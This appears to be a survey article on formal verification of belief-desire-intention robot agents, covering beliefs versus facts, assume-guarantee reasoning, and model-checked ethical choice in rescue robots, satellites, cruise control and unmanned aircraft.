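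Dennis and colleagues also argue that proving properties of the agent alone is more honest about assumptions. If engineers put the robot and its surroundings into one large model, their assumptions about the surroundings end up deep in the model's code, where users and even the modellers may lose sight of them. With a proof about the agent alone, anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the world has to write down the missing assumptions.

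Fisher and colleagues observe that we call a person's behaviour safe if they have considered all the information they have and competently made the safest decision they think possible. They propose to judge an agent the same way. They also think that deliberate danger may be worse than accidental danger, since few safeguards would help against a robot that knowingly chose to do harm. If an accident happens, a proof about the agent's choices lets investigators rule out a deliberate choice to do harm and look for a false belief.

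Fisher and colleagues conclude that verification should be split into two analyses, one of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and one of whether those beliefs are accurate. Their work covers the first. They make a good case for the split, but stopping at the first analysis is justified only if someone else does the second.

### When the agent does not know

The property □¬bad is about facts, and a square of rubble either contains a survivor or it doesn't. An agent, however, can have no belief either way, like the household robot with the broken camera. This means that "always believes that nothing bad is happening" differs from "never believes that something bad is happening".

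Suppose a rescue robot, l, clears rubble from one square by dropping it onto another. In PSL, the two requirements need separate facts, `human(sq)` and `empty(sq)`:

- Permissive: □(A(l, drop(sq)) → ¬B(l, human(sq)))
- Strict: □(A(l, drop(sq)) → B(l, empty(sq)))

The permissive rule forbids dropping rubble where the robot believes there is a survivor. The strict rule allows it only where the robot believes there is none. PSL does not require beliefs to be consistent, so there are four cases.

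| What the robot believes about the square | Permissive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a human | forbids the drop | forbids the drop |
| It is empty | allows it | allows it |
| Neither | allows it | forbids it |
| Both | forbids it | allows it |

A cautious specifier can require both rules, which leaves only the second row as permission to act.

Suppose a survivor is lying in the square and the sensor has missed them. If the sensor reports nothing because dust covers the lens, only the strict rule protects the survivor. If the sensor wrongly reports that the square is empty, neither rule does.

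The strict rule also fails if the program turns silence into a positive belief, which is what the search robot of Dennis and colleagues does. The code in Fisher and Dennis includes this plan, here slightly simplified:

```
+!leave : {B at(X,Y), ¬B human, ¬B area_empty, B unchecked(X1,Y1)}
          ← +empty(X,Y); -at(X,Y); +at(X1,Y1); move_to(X1,Y1)
```

If the robot is in a square and does not believe it sees a human, it records the square as empty and moves on. A robot with a dead sensor would therefore record all nine squares as empty, conclude that the area is empty and leave. This would satisfy the formula, which requires that the robot leave only if it believes it has found someone or believes the area is empty. Fisher and colleagues accept this result for a survivor whom the sensors cannot detect under rubble, arguing that the robot made the best decision it could with the information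 it had. That is a fair defence of a robot that looked and saw nothing but a poor one of a robot that never looked, and this program does not distinguish the two cases. A specifier who relies on the strict rule therefore has to check where the positive belief comes from.

Three rules for an unmanned aircraft, which Fisher and colleagues translated from the British Rules of the Air and proved of an agent, treat ignorance in three different ways:

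- □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))
- □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))
- □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

The rule on taxiing is strict, so an aircraft whose radio has failed stays where it is. The rule on approaching objects requires no action if the sensors miss the other aircraft. Under the aerodrome rule, silence from the tower counts as no instruction, so the aircraft keeps to the normal left-hand turns if a message gets lost.

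The first two rules also conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is turning near an aerodrome, the rules require the agent both to believe and not to believe that it is heading right. Fisher and colleagues mention that verification can expose inconsistencies in the Rules of the Air. This is a useful by-product because the rules were written for human pilots, who would know which rule to break when two conflict.

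Under the strict rule, the rescue robot with a dusty lens stops clearing rubble, and a buried survivor may die waiting. But the strict rule is usually the better default for a robot that can safely stand still.

### Trying every combination of percepts

A proof about an agent's beliefs has to account for every input the agent could receive from outside. Dennis and colleagues read the program to list every percept it could receive, then wrote a verification environment that supplies a random selection from the list. AJPF explores every outcome of each random choice. Their cruise-control agent has four possible percepts: the gap ahead is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each can be present or absent, so there are 16 combinations every time the percepts change.

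Some of these combinations look absurd, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor might report that. Because AJPF includes such combinations, any formula it proves holds for every pattern of percepts in the environment, however unlikely. However, a violation it finds may come from a run that could never happen.

The number of combinations doubles with every input, so Dennis and colleagues often had to leave some out. In most of the satellite checks, for example, the agent could be told it was near the middle of the formation but not near any other position. Their tables list the inputs for each satellite proof, so a reader can see what the proof leaves out without reading the code.

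Many useful properties fail if the world can do anything. For example, a satellite cannot reach its position if its engines never work. Dennis and colleagues therefore check ψ → φ instead of the property φ alone, where ψ states how the world is assumed to behave. AJPF then disregards the runs on which ψ is false.

Somebody else can establish ψ by other means, such as testing the engines or analysing the controller mathematically. In this division of work, called assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and the guarantees of some components discharge the assumptions of others.

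Checking the two rescue robots separately took less effort than checking them together. AJPF verified that the searcher sends a message whenever it finds someone (52 states, 18 seconds) and that the lifter frees the person whenever it receives such a message (28 states, 7 seconds). If messages arrive, it follows by simple logic that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Checking both robots together gave the same conclusion but took 254 states and 78 seconds.

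The method needs care when two components depend on each other. If the searcher is guaranteed to behave correctly only when the lifter does, and vice versa, both guarantees may be true even though both robots fail. This problem doesn't arise in the rescue example because the dependence runs only from searcher to lifter.

### A derivation from belief to fact

Dennis and colleagues also used this method to get from beliefs to facts. They wanted to show that the search robot really finds a human on a three-by-three grid. AJPF had already proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will believe at some point that it is in each of the nine squares. They added three assumptions:

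- **Correct sensors.** At all times, the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement.** At all times, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- **A stationary human.** There is one square in which the human stays throughout.

Suppose that the human is in square (1,2). The argument then goes as follows.

1. Assume, for contradiction, that the robot never believes it sees a human.
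2. By the formula that AJPF proved, at some moment the robot believes it is in (1,2).
3. Since movement is correct, the robot is in (1,2) at that moment.
4. The human has not moved, so both are in (1,2).
5. Since the sensors are correct, the robot believes it sees a human. This contradicts step 1.
6. The robot therefore does believe at some moment that it sees a human. Since the sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square, so the robot has found the human.

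An automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the result for this grid. Only step 2 depends on the agent's program. If the human crawls from square to square, step 4 fails, and the robot and the human may never meet. If rubble hides the human from the sensors, step 5 fails.

Step 5 uses one direction of the "if and only if", that the sensors miss nobody, and step 6 uses the other, that they raise no false alarms. The argument uses only half of the assumption about movement, namely that the robot is where it believes it is.

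The assumption about sensors also covers some software, because the interpreter must turn each percept into a belief at the right time. Dennis and colleagues note that model checking could include this conversion by using PSL's percept operator, P. It would still be an assumption that the sensors turn the state of the world into percepts correctly.

The derivation for a prohibition is shorter and shows how the permissive and strict rules differ. Here `empty` and `human`, without B, stand for the facts about the square.

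| Rule proved of the agent | Assumption needed about the sensors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| □(A drop → B empty) | □(B empty → empty): never report an occupied square as empty | □(A drop → empty) |
| □(A drop → ¬B human) | □(human → B human): never miss a human | □(A drop → ¬human) |

A sensor that stops reporting breaks the second assumption but not the first. The strict rule therefore relies less on the hardware, provided that the agent drops beliefs that are no longer true and the program does not add the belief `empty` on its own.

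### What Dennis and colleagues proved in three scenarios

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to the rescue robots, to satellites that fly in formation and to adaptive cruise control. The table shows some of their results, with times measured on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook.

| System | What AJPF proved | Assumptions in the formula | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot, 3×3 grid | It believes it can leave only if it believes it has found someone or the area is empty | None | 52 | 31 s |
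| Search robot, 6×6 grid | The same | None | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
| Satellite, no thruster faults | It eventually believes it is holding its position | Planning works, and carrying out a plan leads to the position | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, any thruster may break | The same, or it believes a thruster is broken | The same | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Satellite, one thruster may break | It eventually believes it is holding its position | Also, changing fuel lines works and no fault leads to an abort | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
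| Leader of four satellites | It eventually believes they have formed a line | Every satellite responds | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Cruise control, one lane | It accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe | None | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
| Cruise control, several lanes | It changes lane only if it believes that is safe | None | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

Verification time depends on more than the number of states. The search robot on the larger grid had a small fraction of the single-lane car's states but took twice as long to verify, because Gwendolen was slow to process the robot's inference rules about which squares are empty.

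#### Satellites

A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so it has to deal with many faults on its own. Each satellite in the project had thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster. If one line ruptured, the agent could switch to the other. The programmers had written the agent without verification in mind. They had tested it on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures.

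Nobody could prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path, since a leaking fuel line can push it off. Fisher and colleagues therefore split the claim in two. The first claim, that the satellite will notice if it leaves its path, is about sensors. The second, that it will form the intention to return if it notices, is about the agent, and AJPF can check it. They write the condition in the second claim as B ¬on_path, which PSL does not allow. It could be replaced with ¬B on_path or with belief in a separate fact such as `off_path`. A satellite with a dead position sensor would satisfy only ¬B on_path, so the choice determines whether the satellite must try to correct a drift it has not observed.

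The checks found faults that the tests had missed. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster was reported broken again just after the agent had repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added plans for both cases. Fisher and colleagues also describe a satellite that received a new destination during a repair and tried to move to two places at once. These are faults in decision-making under unusual timing, and a search through all combinations of percepts is clearly better at finding them than a finite set of tests.

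The assumptions deserve as much attention as the results. The assumption "No fault leads to an abort" removes part of the behaviour under examination, because the agent itself decides when to abort, even though the wording suggests a statement about hardware. One of the conclusions is also weaker than intended. Its formula is meant to rule out the leader ever assigning a satellite to two positions at once. As printed, it only rules out assigning a satellite to the left, the middle and the right together, so a leader that assigned one satellite to the left and the middle would satisfy it.

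#### Cruise control

The cruise-control scenario comes closest to a proof about real danger, because somebody else had already done the physics. In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. Their rules depend on a safe gap. Let the following car have position x_f and speed v_f, and the leading car x_l and v_l. Let ε be the longest reaction time, A the strongest acceleration, b the weakest braking that a car can count on and B the strongest braking possible. In a rearranged form, the gap is safe if

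x_f + (v_f ε + ½Aε²) + (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The left-hand side is where the follower stops if it accelerates for its whole reaction time and then brakes weakly. The right-hand side is where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as possible. If the inequality holds, the follower stops behind the leader even in this worst case.

Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent that receives the result of this calculation as the percept `safe`. They gave it aims that the 2011 proof did not cover, such as driving at the speed limit and keeping to the left-hand lane except to overtake, as British rules require. They then proved the strict rule □(A accelerate → B safe) to show that the new aims had not led the agent to ignore the old constraint.

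If `safe` is always correct, the formula □(A accelerate → B safe) ensures that the car accelerates only when the gap is safe, but not that it never collides. A car that holds a steady speed into the back of a lorry never violates the formula. The rules of 2011 also require a moving car to *brake* whenever the gap is not safe. The agent has a plan for braking when the gap stops being safe, but the published formula does not cover it. A complete derivation would need a second formula about braking, with a limit on the delay, and PSL cannot express that limit in seconds.

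### The objection from faulty perception

An agent can satisfy every formula about its beliefs and still kill someone if its perception is wrong. For example, a robot might believe the road is clear when a pedestrian is crossing it. The same can happen if the sensors work but the definition of danger is wrong, perhaps because a programmer misplaced a bracket in the formula for the safe gap.

The objection is stronger for permissive rules. A robot without any sensors never believes that anyone is in danger, so it never acts against such a belief. Removing a sensor can only make the rule easier to prove. A probabilistic version may have the same problem. Dennis and colleagues hope for theorems showing, for example, that if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, the agent has a 97% chance of never believing that it is in a bad state. This probability also concerns the agent's beliefs, so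 an agent without sensors could reach 100%.

Fisher and colleagues answer by comparing the agent with a pilot. When authorities certify an aircraft, they examine the instruments and controls in detail, but they usually assume that a pilot with proper information will try to keep the aircraft safe. An agent's intentions can be inspected, unlike a pilot's, so a proof can replace that assumption. On this view, the proof is not meant to cover the instruments, which engineers have to test whether a pilot or an agent is flying.

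This is a good reply to the claim that the proof is useless. It is less convincing as a standard of safe behaviour, because we expect more of people than consistency with their beliefs. In *Workshop Report*, an account of a 2019 meeting on nuclear robots, Luckcuck compares the agent to a learner driver. Almost any action the learner takes could be unsafe, and the skill lies in choosing it only when it is safe. When he applies this to a robot, he adds "(it believes)" and assumes that its sensors are correct. But a driving examiner would fail a learner who pulled out without looking, even if the learner believed the road was clear. The comparison therefore supports the strict rule, together with a requirement that the agent check before it acts.

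Later guidance from the same researchers sets a stricter standard, under which a false belief does not excuse unsafe behaviour. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck co-wrote *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), which RAIN, a British research hub for nuclear robotics, produced with staff of the nuclear regulator. It recommends formal proof for an autonomous system's decisions. It also says that a wrong interpretation of sensor data must not lead to unsafe behaviour. If the designers cannot ensure this directly, they should put a "governor", which is simpler and easier to analyse, between the component that interprets the data and the rest of the robot.

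#### A nuclear safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, drafted one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond more than ten metres deep. They consider one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents, which they expect to expose a worker to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation. They describe two ways to control this hazard.

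In the simpler method, whiskers around the robot press switches on contact, and the switches cut power to the propellers without involving any beliefs. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use this method now. But it can only stop the robot, whereas an agent could steer around the obstacle.

The other method uses an agent whose rules a model checker has verified. A learned image classifier helps the robot navigate, but Anderson and Dennis consider it currently infeasible to make any safety claim about such a classifier. They add an independent sensor, such as ultrasound or a laser scanner, and have the agent take evasive action if *either* source detects an obstacle. The safety argument assumes nothing about the classifier's reliability, so the claimed reliability of detection is that of the second sensor alone, although the classifier may detect obstacles that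 this sensor misses.

This follows the division that Fisher and colleagues proposed and supplies both parts. The proof covers the agent's choice, and conventional engineering evidence covers its belief. Anderson and Dennis judge that the tools for the second method are not mature enough, since AJPF and Gwendolen are academic software that runs on Java rather than on a real-time system built for safety-critical use. According to Luckcuck, most nuclear operators at the 2019 workshop made no safety claims for software by default and assumed that it would fail.

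#### Definitions and learned perception

Better sensors do not help if the definition of danger is wrong. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a hypothetical inspector who asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it cannot go to a certain waypoint. The rover tests the instruction without moving and replies that, on its map, the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. This tells the inspector that the rover applies the rule, but the rover could give the same answer if someone had moved the drum or if the minimum distance were too short. RAIN recommends that a robot keep checking whether its map still matches its surroundings, which deals with the moved drum. People who know the site have to set the minimum distance through a hazard analysis.

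The cruise-control scenario is the best case here, because `safe` has an exact definition and a separate proof shows that following the rules based on it prevents collisions. Safe-ROS uses only a 5 cm threshold, and a household robot's `endangers(mop(hall))` is not based on any physical theory. Definitions that depend on the predicted outcomes of actions raise further problems.

Perception has become harder to account for since 2013, because robots now often recognise people and obstacles with neural networks, whose errors are hard to describe in a formula such as "correct sensors". Some recent work replaces that all-or-nothing assumption with measured error rates. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build models of a perception component that give a range for each probability and provably err on the side of caution. A model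 checker can then use these models to bound the risk for the whole system. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with YOLO11 as the object detector.

Error rates measured in one environment may not hold in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls this a fundamental gap in assume-guarantee reasoning, since a proof can be valid even when its assumptions are false where the robot works. Its method uses data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the old model still applies, and weakens the safety guarantee accordingly.

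Neither method was designed for BDI agents, which need definite beliefs to choose plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists converting a network's outputs into reliable beliefs as an open problem, and suggests attaching probabilities to beliefs or using logics that tolerate contradictions. With probabilities, the requirement □(A accelerate → B safe) would also have to specify how probable `safe` must be before the car may accelerate.

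## Properties for situations where every option carries danger

An agent with good sensors and a correct definition of danger can still have only dangerous options. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights to the left, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The unmanned aircraft can turn left, turn right or carry on, and each may damage something or hurt someone.

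Here, sel(p) means that the agent believes it has selected plan p, and bad(p) means that it believes p is dangerous. A flat prohibition on dangerous plans is □¬(sel(p) ∧ bad(p)) for every plan p. Once all three plans are bad, any program that selects one violates this property. A program could avoid the violation by selecting nothing, but an aircraft without brakes would keep rolling, with the same result as carrying on. The property also cannot be used to compare programs here, because a model checker would report the same violation for a program that hits the lights as for one that steers at the person.

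### Conditional and comparative rules

One way to repair the rule is to make it conditional, so that the agent may select a dangerous plan only if no safe plan exists. For turning left, this is

□((sel(left) ∧ bad(left)) → (bad(right) ∧ bad(straight)))

Another is to make it comparative, so that the agent may select a plan only if nothing less harmful was available. Writing x ≺ y for "x is less harmful than y", the formula for turning left is

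□(sel(left) → (¬(right ≺ left) ∧ ¬(straight ≺ left)))

PSL has no operator for harm, so another part of the program has to work out each comparison and supply it as a named fact. The table applies the rules to the aircraft, using the 2013 paper's ranking, in which hitting a manned aircraft is worse than hitting a person, and both are worse than damaging equipment.

| Rule | Turn left into the lights | Turn right towards the person | Carry on towards the manned aircraft |
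|---|---|---|---|
| Never select a dangerous plan | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Select one only if no safe plan exists | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Select one only if nothing less harmful exists | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

The conditional rule needs only a yes-or-no judgement about whether each plan is safe, but it doesn't constrain the agent when every plan is dangerous, which is when the choice matters most. The comparative rule still applies in that case, but somebody has to rank the plans. If the ranking puts every safe plan ahead of every dangerous one, the comparative rule implies the conditional one.

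A rule that uses "unless" can leave open what the agent should do when the exception applies. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) discuss a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Earlier formal versions of such rules treated "unless" as an inclusive "or". Assadi and Inverardi reject this because it leads to inconsistencies when exceptions are nested, and they use a chain of if, else if and else instead. The chain is also safer for rules about danger. With an inclusive "or", "avoid danger unless no safe plan exists" permits any action once no safe plan exists, whereas with an "else", the rule's author has to specify what the agent should do then.

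Both kinds of rule depend on which plans count as available. An agent that considers only one plan satisfies both trivially, however harmful that plan is.

### Harm through inaction

A rule about which actions an agent may take cannot require it to rescue anyone. A response requirement, such as "if someone is at risk, eventually help", can, but it is a liveness property and permits any delay. The alternative is to treat carrying on as one of the agent's options and predict its outcomes like those of any other. An agent that carries on when a less harmful rescue is available then violates the comparative rule in that state, so the requirement to rescue becomes a safety property.

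Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define an ethical principle so that it covers what an agent allows as well as what it causes. If "nobody is hurt" is a principle in force, the agent considers it unethical "to allow or cause" somebody to be hurt. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics also covers both, since a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

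Ranking "allow" and "cause" equally is a moral position. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem partly to examine the difference between action and inaction. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and people disagree about whether to divert it. A specifier who thinks the difference matters can list "injures a person" and "lets a person be injured" as separate concerns with different ranks.

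### A robot, a hole and two humans

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a robot that may break a safety rule to save someone. Winfield had earlier tested the idea on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck headed for a target while others, standing in for humans, drove towards a hole. The first robot normally had to avoid collisions, but it could move into a "human's" path to make the "human" swerve. With one "human", it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

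A part of the program called the consequence engine makes this choice. It sits between the robot's list of possible actions and its normal way of choosing among them. The 2015 version has two rules.

1. **Model applicable actions.** For each action the robot could take now, the engine runs a simulation and attaches the predicted outcomes for the humans and for the robot.
2. **Evaluate outcomes.** The engine gives each outcome a harm score, which is 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total for humans, and from those it keeps only the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

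The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target. If every action is equally safe for the humans, the first filter removes nothing and the robot chooses by its own safety. The scores count harm from inaction in full. If a human is about to fall, standing clear scores 10 for danger to the humans and blocking the way scores 4, so the robot drives into the human's path.

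The scores represent how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Dennis and colleagues add them up so that the engine can account for the number of people harmed, but with these values three collisions (12) would count as worse than one fall (10). This cannot happen with two humans, so people might not notice the problem until a third arrived.

#### What AJPF could and could not prove

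Model checking needs a finite world, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that no human ever falls, because in some states the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching them. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the environment report when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to them. These reports did not affect the robot's behaviour and existed only so that a formula could mention them. AJPF then proved a conditional property for each human, which is printed for H1 as

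□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

The scope of the first □ ends before the arrow, so the formula means that if H1 is in danger and reachable in *every* state of the run, the robot never believes that H1 has fallen. But a human has to move at least once before the robot can tell that they are in danger, so the condition is false at the start of every run. The printed formula is therefore true of any program run from this starting position, including one that pushes H1 into the hole.

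Dennis and colleagues conclude from their checks that the robot keeps humans out of harm's way if it can, which is a much stronger claim. It could mean that whenever H1 is in danger and reachable, H1 does not fall from then on:

□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides from 2021, explains the result differently. On her reading, H1 never falls as long as the robot has a safe path to H1 every time it believes H1 is in danger:

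□(B(r, danger(h1)) → B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

The three formulas give different results on simple runs. In each run, H1 starts out of danger, and the robot stops believing that H1 is in danger once H1 has fallen.

| Run | As printed | "Whenever" | 2021 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 is in danger and reachable, the robot ignores this, and H1 falls | true | false | false |
| H1 is in danger behind the hole and falls | true | true | true |
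| The robot saves H1 once, but later H1 is in danger behind the hole and falls | true | false | true |

The version in the slides matches the conclusion best, because under it the last run does not count as the robot's fault. AJPF may well have checked a formula with different brackets from the printed one, but a reader cannot tell which formula was checked.

#### Why one human kept falling

Dennis and colleagues ran a probabilistic model checker on an exported copy of the model and found that H1 never falls and that H2 falls with probability 0.71875. The cause is the robot's first move. At the start it cannot tell that anyone is in danger, so all its safe moves pass the filter and it takes the one that ends nearest its target, which is always the same far corner. The hole then lies between the robot and H2. The probability would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among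 the equally near squares.

The grid figures also differ greatly from those for the e-pucks. In the grid, at least one human always survives, and both survive about 28% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the cruder environment, where the robot can cross the whole arena in one step.

AJPF also proved the conditional property for H2, even though H2 usually falls. The property is not violated when the robot has no safe path, and here the robot's own move removed that path. Any rule of the form "unless no safe option exists" has this weakness if it covers only the present choice. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine simulates one action at a time and cannot predict when an action will leave only bad options.

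Later work compares whole courses of action instead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the paper's model, Hal survives the two hours until his next delivery with probability 0.16 if he waits. If he steals at once, both live with probability 0.6, but Carla may die. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether, in hindsight, another choice would have been less likely to lead to the moral violation that occurred. It then selects the policy with the lowest probability of such regret. Kolker and colleagues note that planners which impose a single moral constraint may find no solution, whereas theirs always returns the least unacceptable policy. On the grid, their planner could in principle identify the corner as a bad place to wait.

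#### The engine by itself

The grid tests the engine in only a few situations, so Dennis and colleagues also checked it without any world around it. A verification environment offered four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each could have any combination of four outcomes, namely the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 possibilities per action and 65,536 altogether. The engine stored its predictions and selections as beliefs, so that PSL could refer to them. With the brackets where the explanation in the paper requires them, the main result is

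□((sel(a₁) ∧ out(a₁, human in hole)) → (out(a₂, human in hole) ∧ out(a₃, human in hole) ∧ out(a₄, human in hole)))

If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. An action that puts the human in the hole scores at least 10 for the human and any action that does not scores at most 4, so the filter would have removed the selected action if any other action avoided that outcome. The paper calls the other actions "equally bad", but "at least as bad" is more accurate, because some may also involve a collision.

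Another formula, for the robot's own safety, requires that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every other action puts the human in the hole, puts the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision. This is weaker than the order it is meant to check. Suppose a₁ causes a human collision and puts the robot in the hole, while a₂ causes only the human collision. A faulty engine that selected a₁ would still satisfy the formula, because a₂ also involves the human in a collision. To check the order exactly, the formula would have to require that a₂ be worse for the human than a₁.

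### Ranking the concerns of an unmanned aircraft

The example of the aircraft with failed brakes comes from earlier work, in which Dennis and colleagues built ethical choice into a BDI agent's plan selection. They extended the Gwendolen language into one called Ethan. They assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical and follow the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics only when no plan applies or when the plans it has tried have not worked. It then asks an external planner for new plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate.

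The general concerns, from most to least serious, are harm to people, to animals, to the aircraft itself and to property. Each phase of flight has its own concrete list with numerical ranks, in which a higher number is worse. Let n_k(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. The order on plans then amounts to this:

p is more ethical than q if n_k(p) < n_k(q) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ.

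No number of minor violations can outweigh one major violation. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing place | Ranks of the concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent rejects landing in the field with people because only that plan violates a rank 5 concern. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but the power-line plan is worse at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

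In the verified scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the turning rule (rank 2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks the same collision, as well as a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3) and a breach of the low-flying rule (rank 2). AJPF let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so each plan might succeed or fail. It proved four formulas, one for each concern. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 states. Together, the formulas establish that if the selected plan violates some concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

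The four formulas do not quite establish that nothing less harmful was available. They would all still hold if the agent tried the emergency landing before the return to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the landing is clearly worse by the agent's own order. Dennis and colleagues say that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

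*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the fuller version of the work, reports a proof that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) also summarise the earlier proof in conditional form: the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical one. The qualification about beliefs matters because the planner supplies the labels on the plans. If the planner overlooks a person in a field, the agent will land there believing the plan is ethical, and the proof will still be valid.

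According to Dennis's 2021 slides, the team explored the possibilities in three ways. They gave the agent anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns, they fixed the plans and varied which were available, and they fixed the plans and varied which succeeded. The anonymous plans test the ordering mechanism in general. Varying availability tests whether the ranking gives sensible answers, such as landing the aircraft on a public road only when no empty field is available.

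### A robot that generates its own rescue plans

The consequence engine can only filter the actions it receives. This did not matter in the grid, because the list contained every square, but a real robot cannot list everything it might do. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore gave their robot's ethical layer its own planner. If every task that the ordinary controller suggests would leave a human too close to danger, the planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A simulation predicts how each task would turn out, and a small BDI program picks the best one. The layer also logs its beliefs and comparisons so investigators can later reconstruct each decision.

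Bremner and colleagues tested their program with Asimov's laws as its ethical code, while noting the laws' shortcomings. The program compares two tasks first by how far the human stays from danger, then by how well each carries out a human's order, and then by how far the robot stays from danger. They tried it on two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the human, in an arena with a safe object and a dangerous one. In one experiment, the "human" ordered the robot to walk to the dangerous object and then walked towards it too. The robot at first ignored the order and stepped into the "human's" path. Once the "human" stopped, the robot went to the dangerous object as instructed. The trials are a demonstration rather than a measure of reliability, because Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each experiment and the robot could walk twice as fast as the "human".

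The formal proof covers the BDI program. Write t₁ ≺ t₂ with a subscript to say that t₁ is better than t₂ for the human's safety (hd), for obedience (ro) or for the robot's safety (rd). With the relations arranged to match their stated meaning, the three properties are

1. □(sel(t₁) → ¬(t₂ ≺_hd t₁))
2. □((sel(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺_ro t₁) → t₁ ≺_hd t₂)
3. □((sel(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺_rd t₁) → (t₁ ≺_ro t₂ ∨ t₁ ≺_hd t₂))

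The robot never selects a task if the other is safer for the human. It disobeys only to protect the human, and it endangers itself only to obey or to protect the human. Unlike the formulas for the consequence engine and the aircraft, these three formulas together capture how the laws rank two tasks. If the laws ranked t₂ above t₁, one of the three comparisons would decide it, and the formula for that comparison would fail. The formulas do not cover the program's tie-breaker, which compares walking distances or waiting times when two tasks are equal under all three laws.

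The first and third formulas are printed with terms reversed, an easy mistake in comparative formulas because both versions look equally plausible. The first swaps t₁ and t₂, so it would forbid the robot to select the task that is *better* for the human. The third swaps the safety of the human and the robot. Dennis corrects this in a 2025 talk, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*.

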